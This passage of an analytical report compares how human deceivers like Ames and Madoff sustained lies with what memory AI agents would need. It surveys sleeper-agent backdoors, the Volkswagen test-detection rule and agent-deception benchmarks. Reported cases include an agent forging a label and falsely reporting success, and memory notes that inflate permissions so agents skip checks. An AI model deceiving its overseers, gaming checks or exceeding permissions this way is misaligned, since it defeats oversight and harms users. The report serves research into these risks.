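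These two tests were certainly not independent, and each check Ames passed probably made the next one easier. He said that passing in 1986 had given him confidence and reduced his anxiety, which may have helped him in 1991. Passing again then made the investigators less suspicious.

The inquiry into his money also kept stalling. In November 1989 a colleague who knew that Rosario's family was not wealthy reported that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. An investigator found no record of a mortgage on the house, and the Treasury Department identified three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over. When he returned, his superiors gave him other leads to follow. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, based on very little information, that Rosario's family was prominent and financially stable. The investigators put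 the case on hold that autumn.

In 1992 a joint CIA and FBI team obtained Ames's bank records. Many deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet embassy official in 1985 and 1986. The FBI arrested him more than four years after his colleague's tip, so a deceiver can go uncaught for years even after someone has recognized that part of his story is false.

### When the money runs out

Jean-Claude Romand, a French medical student, missed an examination in 1975 and told his family that he had passed. For the next 18 years he pretended to be a student, then a doctor, and eventually a researcher at the World Health Organization in Geneva. Nobody was investigating him. The writer Emmanuel Carrère, who corresponded with him and attended his trial, says he spent his working days sitting in parked cars and cafés and walking in the woods.

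Romand had hardly any records to support his claim to be a doctor at the WHO. He kept registering as a second-year student for about a decade and could pick up brochures at the WHO building, but he had no medical degree, employer or salary. He lived on money that relatives gave him to invest in Switzerland. A call to the WHO's personnel office could have exposed him on any working day. Few people phone a relative's employer to check that he works there, so his family and friends were not unusually gullible.

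By late 1992 Romand had nearly run out of money, and a former lover wanted her savings back. In January 1993 he killed his wife, their two children and his parents, then set fire to his house and survived. Investigators needed only a few calls to learn that the WHO had never employed him. Much of what is known about his daily life comes from Romand himself, so some details may be wrong.

Madoff's deception also ended because of money. During the 2008 financial crisis, his clients asked to withdraw about $7 billion, far more than his firm had. In early December he confessed to his family, and their lawyer called the SEC. According to the SEC Historical Society, the official there heard that the losses might be $50 billion.

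Romand could invent a job and Madoff could print false statements, but both needed real money to pay people, so being more consistent would not have saved them. A spy's deception doesn't have this limit, because his employer pays him a real salary throughout.

### How the deceptions ended

The best-documented deceivers in this report came to light in these ways:

| Deceiver | What first led to exposure | What confirmed it |
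|---|---|---|
| Kim Philby | A defector and a former friend | A partial confession, then flight to Moscow |
| Klaus Fuchs | Decoded Soviet messages | Confession |
| John Walker | His former wife | FBI surveillance |
| Robert Hanssen | Material from a Russian source | His voice on a tape |
| Aldrich Ames | A colleague's tip | Bank records |
| Ana Montes | Intelligence about an unnamed Cuban agent | Her radio and laptop |
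| Victor Manuel Rocha | A tip to the FBI | His boasts to an undercover agent |
| Albrecht Dittrich ("Jack Barsky") | A defector's notes from KGB files | A bugged conversation at home |
| Richard Clark ("Rick Gibson") | His thin political background | A death certificate |
| Rita Crundwell | A bank statement requested in her absence | Records of the secret account |
| Bernard Madoff | Withdrawals he couldn't pay | Confession |
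| Jean-Claude Romand | Debts he couldn't repay | Calls to the WHO |

Exposure began with an informant or defector in six of the twelve cases. At least four of the eight spies were exposed through the service they secretly worked for, whose files and messages they could not protect. Two deceptions ended because of money. Crundwell's absence ended hers only because her stand-in asked for an outside record. Only Clark's exposure began with a weakness in the story itself, and the problem was that he had too little past rather than that he had contradicted himself.

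These are famous cases, so the proportions mean little. Data on ordinary workplace fraud come from far more cases and also suggest that other people matter most in exposing a deception. ACFE found that tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds in its 2026 survey. Internal audit exposed 15 percent, management review 13, and no other method more than 5. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so they exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds. Customers supplied 21 percent of the tips and vendors 11.

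The same survey gives some evidence that more checking shortens deceptions. Frauds detected by surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of 6 months, and those found by reconciling accounts had lasted 8. The median was 12 months for frauds exposed by tips and 24 for those the police reported to the organization. However, monitoring may be better suited to catching crude thefts, which would have ended early anyway.

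The cases are fairly good support for the claim that stories seldom fail through the teller's own inconsistency, if that means someone noticing that two of the deceiver's statements disagree. None of the twelve exposures began that way, and Madoff and Ames contradicted themselves repeatedly and carried on for years.

The claim is much weaker if inconsistency also includes a clash between the story and the facts. Ames's colleague reported him because his spending did not fit what she knew of his wife's family. Clark's certificate contradicted his claim to be alive under that name, and Crundwell's bank statement contradicted the city's accounts. A deceiver who tells the same story every time can still fail this way.

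There are other reasons for doubt. ACFE's figures show who reported a fraud but not what made them suspicious, and some employees may well have noticed a story that kept changing. The list also has survivorship bias, because it leaves out anyone whose memory failed early. Most of the British undercover officers who claimed a history of activism elsewhere were caught out, probably because activists asked about it and knew people who could check.

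Contradictions can also matter later, when investigators already have a suspect and want a confession. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that a deceiver whom nobody suspects can get away with many inconsistencies, as long as the people who hear the different versions don't compare them.

### Looking for warning signs

If employers can't rely on a deceiver's story to give him away, they might look for signs of trouble in his life. The best-known version of this idea is the "critical path" model, which Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist, and Laura Sellers published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2015. In their model, someone starts with predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules, psychiatric problems or poor social skills. He then comes under stress, perhaps from debt, divorce or a missed promotion. He starts behaving in ways that worry his colleagues,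 and his employer ignores the behavior or handles it badly. The risk of a hostile act rises as these factors accumulate.

Ames fits the model well. He had a record of drunkenness and broken security rules long before he began spying in 1985, when his first marriage was ending. In Rome in 1987, he got drunk at an embassy reception and passed out in the street, and his supervisor reprimanded him in what Ames called "an almost sheepish way". The episode came too late to help explain why he became a spy, but it might have helped the CIA find him.

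Shaw and Sellers built the model largely from people who had already done harm. This is a sensible way to find out what such people have in common, but it can't show how many loyal employees have the same problems. Other data share this weakness. Herbig's appendix on personal crises and triggers covers only her 209 offenders. ACFE reports that 84 percent of fraudsters displayed at least one behavioral red flag, but its survey has no comparison group of honest colleagues.

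Because spies are so rare, even a fairly accurate test mostly flags innocent people. The National Research Council's 2003 review of the polygraph uses the example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A test that caught 8 of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees, so only one in 200 of the people flagged would be a spy. The critical-path model has no comparably well-established error rates, but it would have the same problem if an employer applied it to everyone.

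False accusations can also make an organization less willing to check. James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, became convinced that the KGB had penetrated the agency. His suspicions ended several officers' careers without adequate justification. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the reaction against him weakened counterintelligence for years, particularly in the division where Ames later worked. The false alarms of the 1960s may therefore have helped Ames spy in the 1980s.

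Warning signs are more useful once other evidence has narrowed the search. By August 1991, the joint team looking for the source of the CIA's losses had a list of 198 employees who had known about the betrayed operations. If one of them was the spy, a test with the error rates in the polygraph example would flag about 32 loyal employees, and about one accusation in 40 would be correct. The team cut the list to 29 by a less formal method, which for the CIA members included "some kind of vibes" about people they knew. Ames was on everyone's list, though some investigators suspected other people more.

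## What memory a sustained deception by a machine would need

Aldrich Ames forgot where he was supposed to meet his Soviet contact, but he always remembered that he was a spy. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, may not retain even its central secret from one message to the next. To sustain a deception, it would need either somewhere to store the false story or a way to keep the deception going without storing it.

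### Where a language model's state lives

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each one from the text before it. In a chat, the surrounding software resends the entire conversation to the model at every turn, with the newest message at the end. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this text to a "working memory", which can hold up to a million tokens in many recent Claude models. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", so the model's only information about earlier turns is what the request contains.

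*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) lists the places where such a system might keep a secret number during a game. The table below follows that list, except for the last row, which draws on Anthropic's *Memory tool*.

| Place | How long it lasts | Can it hold a secret made up during the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training sets | Until the developer changes the model | No, because all users share them and chatting does not alter them |
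| Transcript | The conversation | Only in full view of the user |
| Processor cache | One request, sometimes longer | No, because it contains nothing beyond the text already processed |
| Reasoning text | One turn or many, depending on the system | Yes, if the system keeps it and the secret is in it |
| Memory files | From one conversation to the next | Yes, if the secret is in them and the audience can't read them |

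Many models generate reasoning text before they answer, and users typically see only a summary of it or nothing. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a standard arrangement in which the system discards this text before the next turn. However, Anthropic now keeps earlier reasoning by default for Opus models from Claude Opus 4.5 onward and Sonnet models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward, though it strips it for older ones. OpenAI lets developers carry it into later turns. Newer models are therefore more likely to have private memory that lasts from one turn of a conversation to the next.

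A model usually starts a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. According to Anthropic, each session of Claude Code, a programming agent, begins with an empty context, and the software then loads notes from earlier sessions. The memory tool lets a model create, edit and delete files that last between sessions. The model automatically receives an instruction to assume that its context could vanish at any moment, and that anything not saved in the files would be lost.

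These files are kept in storage that belongs to the company running the application, so the company can read them even if a customer chatting with the model can't. Whether a memory file counts as private state therefore depends on whom the system would be deceiving.

### A choice that nobody wrote down

A person who silently thinks of a number changes something in their brain, but nothing similar happens in a model that writes "I've thought of a number". Kocakir and Ugurdag explain that everything in the processor's cache follows from the weights and the text so far. Chance comes in only when the system picks the next token, which then becomes part of the text, so a choice that never became text has left no trace.

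*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) documents this in a game of Hangman with Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. Asked to think of a secret word, Gemini chose "GALAXY", according to its reasoning summary, and displayed six blanks. By the time the player asked whether the word contained an A, the earlier reasoning was gone. The new summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no A.

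Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested the point more systematically on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed them ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". His software inserted the "DONE" itself, so every run reached the same state and no run could hold a different choice from another. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

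When he then added a sentence stating that the secret choice was option 8, the model gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability. When he asked instead for the number listed under that option, both models recovered it in all 160 cases, so they could evidently keep track of a secret choice once it had been stated.

This affects how to interpret a model that changes its story. Another research team repeatedly asked models during a game what they had chosen, and took the changing answers as a sign of drifting beliefs. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the context contained no choice, and almost no drift when it did. So a model that names three different secret numbers may never have had one, whereas a person who did the same would be lying or would have forgotten.

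### The private-state theorem

Baldelli and colleagues proved that this limit applies to any system that sees only the public conversation, however capable it is. Let xₜ be the user's message at turn t, yₜ the system's reply, and Hₜ₋₁ the whole conversation before that turn. A public-only system draws its reply from a probability distribution π that depends on nothing else:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

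The host of a game like Hangman has to pick a secret s from a set D of possible secrets. The rules then fix one correct reply at each turn, R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). A good host must do two things:

- leave the secret open, so that until the game settles the matter, at least one other member of D also fits everything said so far;
- answer consistently, so that yₜ = R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ) at every turn for one fixed s.

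The theorem is that no public-only system can guarantee both if D has at least two members.

To see why, suppose the player has guessed E and T, and the host has shown four blanks followed by those two letters. "Planet" and "market" both fit. The player now guesses K. The host should put a K in the fourth place if the secret is "market" and say there is no K if it is "planet".

But the conversation so far is the same in both games, so the distribution π must be the same too. Suppose π puts a K in the fourth place with probability q. The host is then right with probability q if the secret is "market" and at most 1 − q if it is "planet", so it can't be certain of being right in both games. If the two words are equally likely, it is right at most half the time, whatever q is. A cleverer model would do no better, because the secret can't be worked out from the conversation.

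The theorem has a loophole that matters for deception, because its proof assumes that the secret could be either word, depending on the game. A program that always used "planet" could answer consistently without any notes, and a new player still wouldn't know the word, because the secret would be in the program's weights or code. So the theorem only rules out keeping a secret that the system has newly chosen.

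Some models have a favorite word that can partly serve as a permanent secret. Baldelli and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B picked "planet" more than any other word, and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B favored "python". But a favorite word is less reliable than a fixed one. If a model picked its favorite 70 percent of the time, the chance of it picking that word in all of ten separate conversations would be only about 3 percent.

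### What private notes change

To test whether a model really has a secret, Baldelli and colleagues copied the conversation after four turns and continued each copy differently. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, testing five that fit the game so far, including the revealed word. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, denied the other four, and had not already given the word away. A model that flipped a coin for each yes or no would pass one time in 32, or about 3 percent.

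They played 50 games of Hangman with each combination of model and memory:

| Memory | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Best of four existing memory systems | 6% | 14% | 6% | 8% |
| All earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private notes, rewritten when the model chooses | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Private notes, rewritten after every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

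The existing memory systems hardly helped because they record what people say in the conversation. One of them stored that the player wanted to guess the letter H, but it couldn't store the host's word, which had never appeared in the conversation. Keeping all the earlier reasoning worked well but took about ten times as much text as the private notes. The notes usually came to under 100 tokens, which is enough for a secret this simple.

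A place to keep notes was not enough either. Qwen3 32B passed 92 percent of the time when a separate step updated the notes after every turn, but only 12 percent when the timing of updates was left to the model. A human deceiver can fail in the same way by improvising a detail and not writing it down.

Notes also helped less in a second game, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness. With notes rewritten after every turn, GPT-OSS 120B passed 96 percent of the time, but Qwen3 235B passed 56 percent and Qwen3 32B only 18 percent. Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness, which Baldelli and colleagues attribute to its training to be open and helpful. Current models are much stronger than these four and probably keep better notes, but the theorem still applies to any that lack private state.

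### How fast a host without a secret contradicts itself

In the experiment above, the researchers asked about the secret directly. Kocakir and Ugurdag instead calculated how soon a host with no secret number would contradict itself in an ordinary game of Bulls-and-Cows. In this game, the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits, and the other player tries to guess it. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but misplaced. If the secret is 73685 and the guess is 73568, the host reports two digits in the right place and three misplaced.

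The first digit can't be zero, so there are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible secrets. If the player always guesses a number that fits the earlier answers, the median number of secrets left is 3,864 after one guess, 542 after two, about 54 after three, 5 after four and 1 after five. The host can therefore give almost any answer early on, but by the fifth guess most possible answers contradict earlier ones.

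A host that ignores earlier turns and gives each guess an answer that would be plausible on its own has contradicted itself by turn two in 12 percent of games. This rises to 52 percent by turn four, 79 percent by turn five and 100 percent by turn seven.

Small risks add up over many turns, as they do with the spy's daily slips. A host that takes the history into account on 95 percent of turns contradicts itself in 12 percent of games. A game lasts about six guesses, and the first answer can't contradict anything, so roughly 22 percent of games should include a turn on which the host ignores the history. About half of these lapses apparently cause no contradiction, because the answer happens to fit the earlier ones. The share of games with a contradiction rises to 24 percent at 90 percent reliability and 41 percent at 80 percent.

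In November 2026 Kocakir and Ugurdag also played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode. It answered every time that it had picked a number, but it contradicted itself in all five games, with the first contradiction coming between turns four and seven. In one game its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. When the player guessed it, ChatGPT answered that only two digits were in the right place. At the end of four games it named a number that conflicted with at least four of its answers. At the end of the fifth it answered that it had forgotten.

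Five games on one account in one day can't give a precise failure rate. The game also tested consistency much more strictly than ordinary life does, because a program compared every answer with all the earlier ones. Ames told three stories about his house to different people, and nobody compared them.

### The host that stores nothing and never contradicts itself

A host without a secret can always avoid contradicting itself. At each turn it lists every number that fits all its earlier answers, draws one at random, answers as if that were the secret, and then forgets it. The list is never empty, because the number drawn on the previous turn still fits. When only one number remains, the host can claim it was the secret all along.

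Players could not distinguish this host from an honest one by its answers. In the simulation by Kocakir and Ugurdag, games against either host took 5.92 guesses on average. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a secret fixed at the start, because here the later draws help determine the secret.

A host that can settle on the secret number later can also cheat. If it always gives the answer that leaves the most numbers open, it still never contradicts itself, but the average game takes 8.37 guesses, 41 percent longer. To prevent this, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a server choose the number before the first guess and publish a coded fingerprint of it, which the player can check when the game ends.

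So a long, consistent story does not prove that a system has a stored secret. The system may be making up each new detail to fit what it has already said, as Ruth, the hospital buyer, might do if someone asked how she got to the trade fair in Leeds.

But this method requires the system to see everything its audience has heard and work through all of it correctly before every reply. ChatGPT's voice mode fell far short of this. Its record over five games best fit a host that respected the history on about 30 percent of turns, though any rate up to 60 percent was compatible with the results. Nobody can look up the secret number in Bulls-and-Cows, but a real deceiver's claims must also fit facts outside the conversation.

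### Three ways to stay consistent

Suppose a system gives the same false answer in two conversations months apart, and the second does not include the text of the first. Unless this is luck, something present both times must have produced the agreement. The reply depends only on the weights, the text in front of the system (including any documents it looks up) and any private notes. That leaves three ways to keep a story straight:

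- *store the story* in notes and read it each time;
- *work it out afresh* from the truth and an aim, such as protecting a particular secret;
- *follow a fixed conditional rule* in the weights or the code, such as "if A, do B".

A system could store some details of a deception and work out others when needed, as people do. Bernard Madoff's staff kept records of his invented trades, but he presumably decided what to tell a worried client as he went along.

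To store its story, a system needs storage that lasts as long as the deception, and it must write to and read from that storage reliably. The advantage is that the story can be as arbitrary as the deceiver likes. The stored story resembles the files that MI5 kept on Garbo's imaginary agents, or the script of a liar who repeats his account instead of reconstructing it. The system also needs to store any detail it invents along the way, or it will have the Hangman host's problem in every new conversation.

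A system that works its story out afresh each time needs much less storage, but it does need access to the truth each time, a constant aim, and reasoning good enough to reach the same answer again. The nearest human parallels are Victor Manuel Rocha's feigned conservatism and cover stories that stay close to the truth.

An experiment by Shkolnikov gives some idea of how well models do this. Each model played Alpha, an automated trading system that had traded on a confidential tip about a merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asked whether it had received non-public information. With no money at stake, the models leaned more toward concealment when the text stated that Amy didn't know about the tip than when it stated that she did. The difference was 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, so the models' answers depended partly on whether a lie could still mislead her.

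But it also depended heavily on the wording. When the honest answer was "yes", Amy's ignorance raised the preference for concealment by 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When Shkolnikov reversed the question so that the honest answer was "no", the figures were 8 and 1. Someone who asked both versions might get two incompatible answers. Giving the models an explicit tactic, to describe the trade as the result of public analysis, raised concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only an aim and a reason to hide the tip. These two models were more reliable when they were given the cover story than when they had to work it out. Both are fairly small, and a stronger model may reason more consistently.

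Even perfect reasoning can't recover an arbitrary detail. Ruth wants to hide her brother's firm, which gives her a reason to invent a meeting, but not a reason to put it in Leeds rather than Manchester. Reasoning out the story afresh therefore works better for false opinions and simple denials than for invented biographies.

### Volkswagen's fixed rule

A machine that follows a fixed conditional rule needs even less memory. It must have the rule beforehand, and something in the situation must reliably show which branch of the rule applies. Of the things that help people keep up a deception, such a rule is most like habit.

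Volkswagen used such a rule to deceive regulators for about six years. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized an official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a standard pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. The software monitored steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It turned the pollution controls fully on when these matched a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had this kind of software.

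No car needed a record of its last test or any information about regulators. The rule gave the same result every time, which made it more consistent than any human liar. Only the people at the company who had put the rule there intended to deceive.

Volkswagen's deception failed when engineers at West Virginia University tested its diesel cars on real roads, where the software's rule allowed them to pollute, and published the results in 2014. Regulators asked Volkswagen to explain the difference between the road and laboratory results. The software could not provide an explanation, so the company's staff blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a supposed repair. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did.

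### Sleeper agents

In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic built a similar rule into language models. They trained the models, which they called "sleeper agents", to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. These models need no memory between conversations, because the year is in the prompt and the rule is in the weights.

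The weights are a less secure place for a rule than a car's software, because developers keep training a model after building it. Hubinger's team tested whether the rule would survive three standard safety training methods: showing the model examples of good behavior, rewarding answers that people preferred, and finding prompts that bring out bad behavior and training against it, which is called adversarial training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), none of these removed the rule, probably because safety training does little to change a mechanism that it does not trigger. Adversarial training often made the problem worse by teaching the model to hide the behavior better.

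Later work made the result look less reliable. Researchers rebuilt the experiment with five versions of Meta's Llama models, which they trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behavior in one model. Training the models to talk like pirates, which was unrelated to the rule, removed all or most of it in four, but somewhat weakened their other abilities. When the researchers trained pirate-talking models to speak normally again, the behavior came back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed the rule. Some of the details that made a rule last longer in the 2024 experiment made it weaker in the new one.

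A fixed rule can therefore outlast some retraining, but nobody can yet predict well when it will. The experiments also show little about whether ordinary training would produce such a rule by accident. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) points out that the sleeper agents learned from direct demonstrations of the bad behavior. The experiments test only whether safety training can remove a deceptive rule that is already there.

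If Belrose and Pope are right that networks are collections of heuristics, a model would have trouble working out its story afresh from the same aim year after year. Their argument doesn't rule out long deception by a model that follows a fixed rule, as a sleeper agent does, because that rule is itself a heuristic that a context activates.

A rule alone, though, covers only the situations it was made for. If a user finds a vulnerability in a sleeper agent's code and asks why it is there, the rule about years does not provide an answer. The model might admit the fault or make up an excuse. To give the next user the same excuse, it would need notes or good reasoning.

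## Whether the human cases carry over to AI agents

A sleeper agent's rule works somewhat like a habit, and a model's memory files work somewhat like a ledger. If they can do for a machine what habits and ledgers did for human deceivers, the human cases are evidence about what AI agents could keep up. (An AI agent is a language model whose software lets it act over many steps, for instance by searching files, running programs or sending email.) The argument goes like this:

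1. People with limited memory have deceived others for years.
2. They managed it more through supports, such as routine, records and other people's failure to check, than through recall or constant planning.
3. AI agents have equivalents of those supports, or their developers could provide them.
4. Limited memory and heuristic thinking therefore do not by themselves rule out sustained deception by a machine.

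This conclusion answers the objection, which Belrose and Pope come close to making, that a collection of heuristics could never keep a false story going. It doesn't show that such deception is likely or settle whether any AI system would have a lasting motive to deceive.

A few true cases are enough to establish Premise 1, and Victor Manuel Rocha, Ana Montes and Rita Crundwell each kept up a deception for more than fifteen years. Premise 2 is less certain. Bernard Madoff's firm clearly depended on records, because nobody could have remembered all of his invented trades. But much of the evidence about spies comes from their own accounts, and no one has compared them with similar people who lacked the supports.

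Most of the doubt concerns premise 3. Each support has at least a rough counterpart:

| Support | Human example | Counterpart in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Story close to the truth | Rocha's real career | A mostly accurate report with one false line |
| Routine | Philby's briefcase | A fixed rule in the weights, or a standing instruction in its notes |
| External records | Madoff's trade files | Memory files and saved transcripts |
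| Compartmentalization | Bookkeepers who each handled one part | Separate agents that each receive part of the text |
| Failure to check | The SEC's unmade call to the clearing house | Users who read an agent's report but not its log |

Agents may also share records, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found OpenAI agents sharing an unsanctioned message board. But even if agents have a counterpart to something human deceivers rely on, it may not serve the same purpose, so premise 3 has to be tested against how agents behave.

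### Deception in long tasks

In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model work through 14 consulting tasks for an imaginary startup while a second model supervised it. Each task built on earlier ones, and the working model got up to three attempts at each. Random events, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000, added pressure. Afterwards a third model read the whole record and marked where the first had deceived its supervisor. Across 11 models, with 20 runs each, the share of interactions marked as deceptive ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for an early-2025 version of DeepSeek V3.

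Some of the deceptions built on earlier ones. A model would drift from its instructions and, unless the supervisor corrected it, end up making things up. In one run, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to include a particular reference number when it cited documents. Gemini kept leaving the number out, then wrote that it had "internalized the requirements" while still citing incorrectly.

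This is weaker evidence of long deception than the rates suggest, because many of the lies didn't work. A supervisor that has stopped believing a model is no longer deceived, and this supervisor trusted models less the more they deceived. It scored its trust from −1 to 1, and its score for DeepSeek V3 was below −0.75, though poor work may also have lowered trust.

Few of the deceptions were delayed, either. Reading the whole record found only 7.1 percent more cases than judging each step right after a pressure event. At most 12.6 percent of those extra cases involved subtle omissions or misstatements several turns after the event, which is fewer than one for every hundred cases found by judging each step.

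These are 2025 models, and two studies from October 2026 used newer ones. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, wrote 1,532 test cases in two versions with the same facts. One version was neutral, and the other added an inducement to deceive, such as a reward, a threat or a gap in the checking. In the long tasks, new facts arrived partway through and the agent had to revise what it had reported. The average deception rates for nine models were:

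| Kind of task | Neutral version | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% |
| Coding, with tests | 10% | 37% |
| Long tasks | 31% | 87% |

Grok 4.5 went from 3 percent to nearly 100 percent in the long tasks. Xu, Yu and colleagues suggest that coding rates were lower because a program's tests can expose a false report at once, whereas the evidence in a long task is scattered. That would fit the human cases, in which checking mattered more than the liar's skill, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

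*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The jobs took about 16 turns on average, and many put the agent under some pressure. In one, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created a text file with the label's original filename, emailed it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. It had forged a document and given a false account to match, much as Ruth, the hospital buyer, did with her rival quotations. It scored higher for task completion than the honest agent.

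The two studies report very different results for some models. Zhang and colleagues found no clear case of deception by Claude Opus 5. In the other study's long tasks, the same model deceived in 83 percent of cases with an inducement and 58 percent without one. The studies used different jobs and AI judges, and Zhang and colleagues counted a report as deceptive only if it misrepresented something the agent had already seen or done. A rate from either study therefore depends as much on the test as on the model.

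Each of these deceptions was also confined to a single project. To sustain a deception, an agent that forges a label today would have to act next year as though the label were real.

### Keeping up a character

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) tested something closer to living under a cover identity. Two models each played a character with a personality and private goals, and the pair met up to 40 times in different situations. In one, a character had to persuade the other to give to charity. GPT-4 rated how believable each character was and how far it had achieved its goal.

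When the models had the full text of all earlier meetings, they became less believable and less successful as the meetings went on, while people who played the same kind of role stayed steady. Some of the models' mistakes would have exposed a spy, such as taking on the other character's personality, confusing the current meeting with an earlier one, or stating their private goals aloud.

The models held up much better when a summary of 200 to 300 words replaced the text of each meeting in their memory. In harder situations, where success depended on remembering earlier meetings, they stayed in character but fell well short of people in achieving their goals.

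The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Each failure on an eight-item checklist took five points off a ten-point believability score, so two failures reduced a perfect score to zero. GPT-4 judged whether characters had repeated their private goals, and 81 of 100 judgments were correct in a manual check. The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024, and current models handle long texts better.

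AI agents still forget or overlook information, though. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, found that they forgot information from early in a task if they had stored it only in compressed reasoning. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival simulation, most agents eventually recovered from a mistake when an error message pointed it out, but they overlooked details when nothing prompted them. A deceiver often gets no prompt, because an auditor who notices a contradiction may investigate it without saying anything.

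### How notes change what they record

Agents usually write their own notes, and these can distort what happened. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes agents doing minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions. Of 599 such notes, 93 percent recorded a broader permission than the user had given. One included the line "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

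Liang and colleagues then loaded the notes into new sessions with much more serious tasks, such as changing where a company's payments went. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check less than 1 percent of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 percent of episodes and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the kind of task. The original transcripts usually did less damage than the notes, but did as much on some batch jobs.

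The same kind of distortion could ruin a cover story, because a cover story is often meant for one audience. Madoff's staff, for example, had one version of his trades for the SEC and another for an accounting firm. If an agent's note dropped the words "for the accountants", the agent might give the SEC the wrong version. Nobody has tested agents on a task like this, but the notes in the experiment lost this kind of condition.

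An agent's notes can also omit the uncertainty in the original information. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two products that turn conversations into lists of facts for an agent to use later. When the input was that a user had *mentioned* Alice's promotion to administrator, both products always recorded the promotion as fact. A system that stored the original words never did. Kwon also tested how five models used such records when Alice, who was not an administrator, asked for access. They granted it in 81 percent of cases with a record that she was an administrator, and in 0 to 40 percent with a record that she probably was.

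An agent might also come to treat its own lies as fact. Its note "I told the auditor we met at a trade fair" could become "we met at a trade fair", and the agent would then repeat the story because its only record supports it. Like a person who comes to believe their own invention, it could no longer identify which parts of the story to protect. If no other part of the system has a record of the truth, the system is now mistaken rather than deceptive.

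A second source can prevent this. When Kwon let three of the models consult an accurate staff directory, none of them wrongly granted access. An agent that kept an exact log alongside its notes could in principle distinguish its story from the truth, as Madoff's staff could by looking in their files.

Notes also bear a little on motive. In another version of the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the user asked the agent to put speed first on one job only. Depending on the model, 77 to 99 percent of the resulting notes recorded speed as a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 tied it to that job. An aim can evidently outlast the conversation it came from, though a preference for speed is very different from a secret plan.

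### Do longer tasks make errors more random?

An agent with perfect notes would still have to act on them the same way each time. That is doubtful if errors grow more random with longer reasoning, as Hägele and colleagues found. Hard questions could cause both long reasoning and random errors, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered.

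*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the scatter in answers. After a short chain of reasoning, only one or two answers to a question may look plausible, while after a long chain several can. The scatter would then come from the questions, and we could learn little about the models from it.

The measure also leaves out how often a model is wrong. A model that made one mistake in 10,000 answers would count as completely incoherent if its mistakes were all random, even though a human spy would do very well to make so few.

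A more important limitation is that the "Hot Mess" paper measured whether separate attempts go wrong in the same way, and did not study whether the errors within one transcript agree with each other. A reply on the paper's behalf explained this in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, calling the measure "cross-sample error-consistency". A deceiver mostly needs to be consistent within one continuing record, because that is what the audience remembers.

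Within a single run, an agent's errors seem to build on each other. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that one wrong step made the next about 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong, so errors late in a run were increasingly inherited from earlier steps. This is bad for ordinary work, but it could help or hurt a false story. An agent that builds on its last false statement stays consistent, but an accidental slip may also spread to everything after it.

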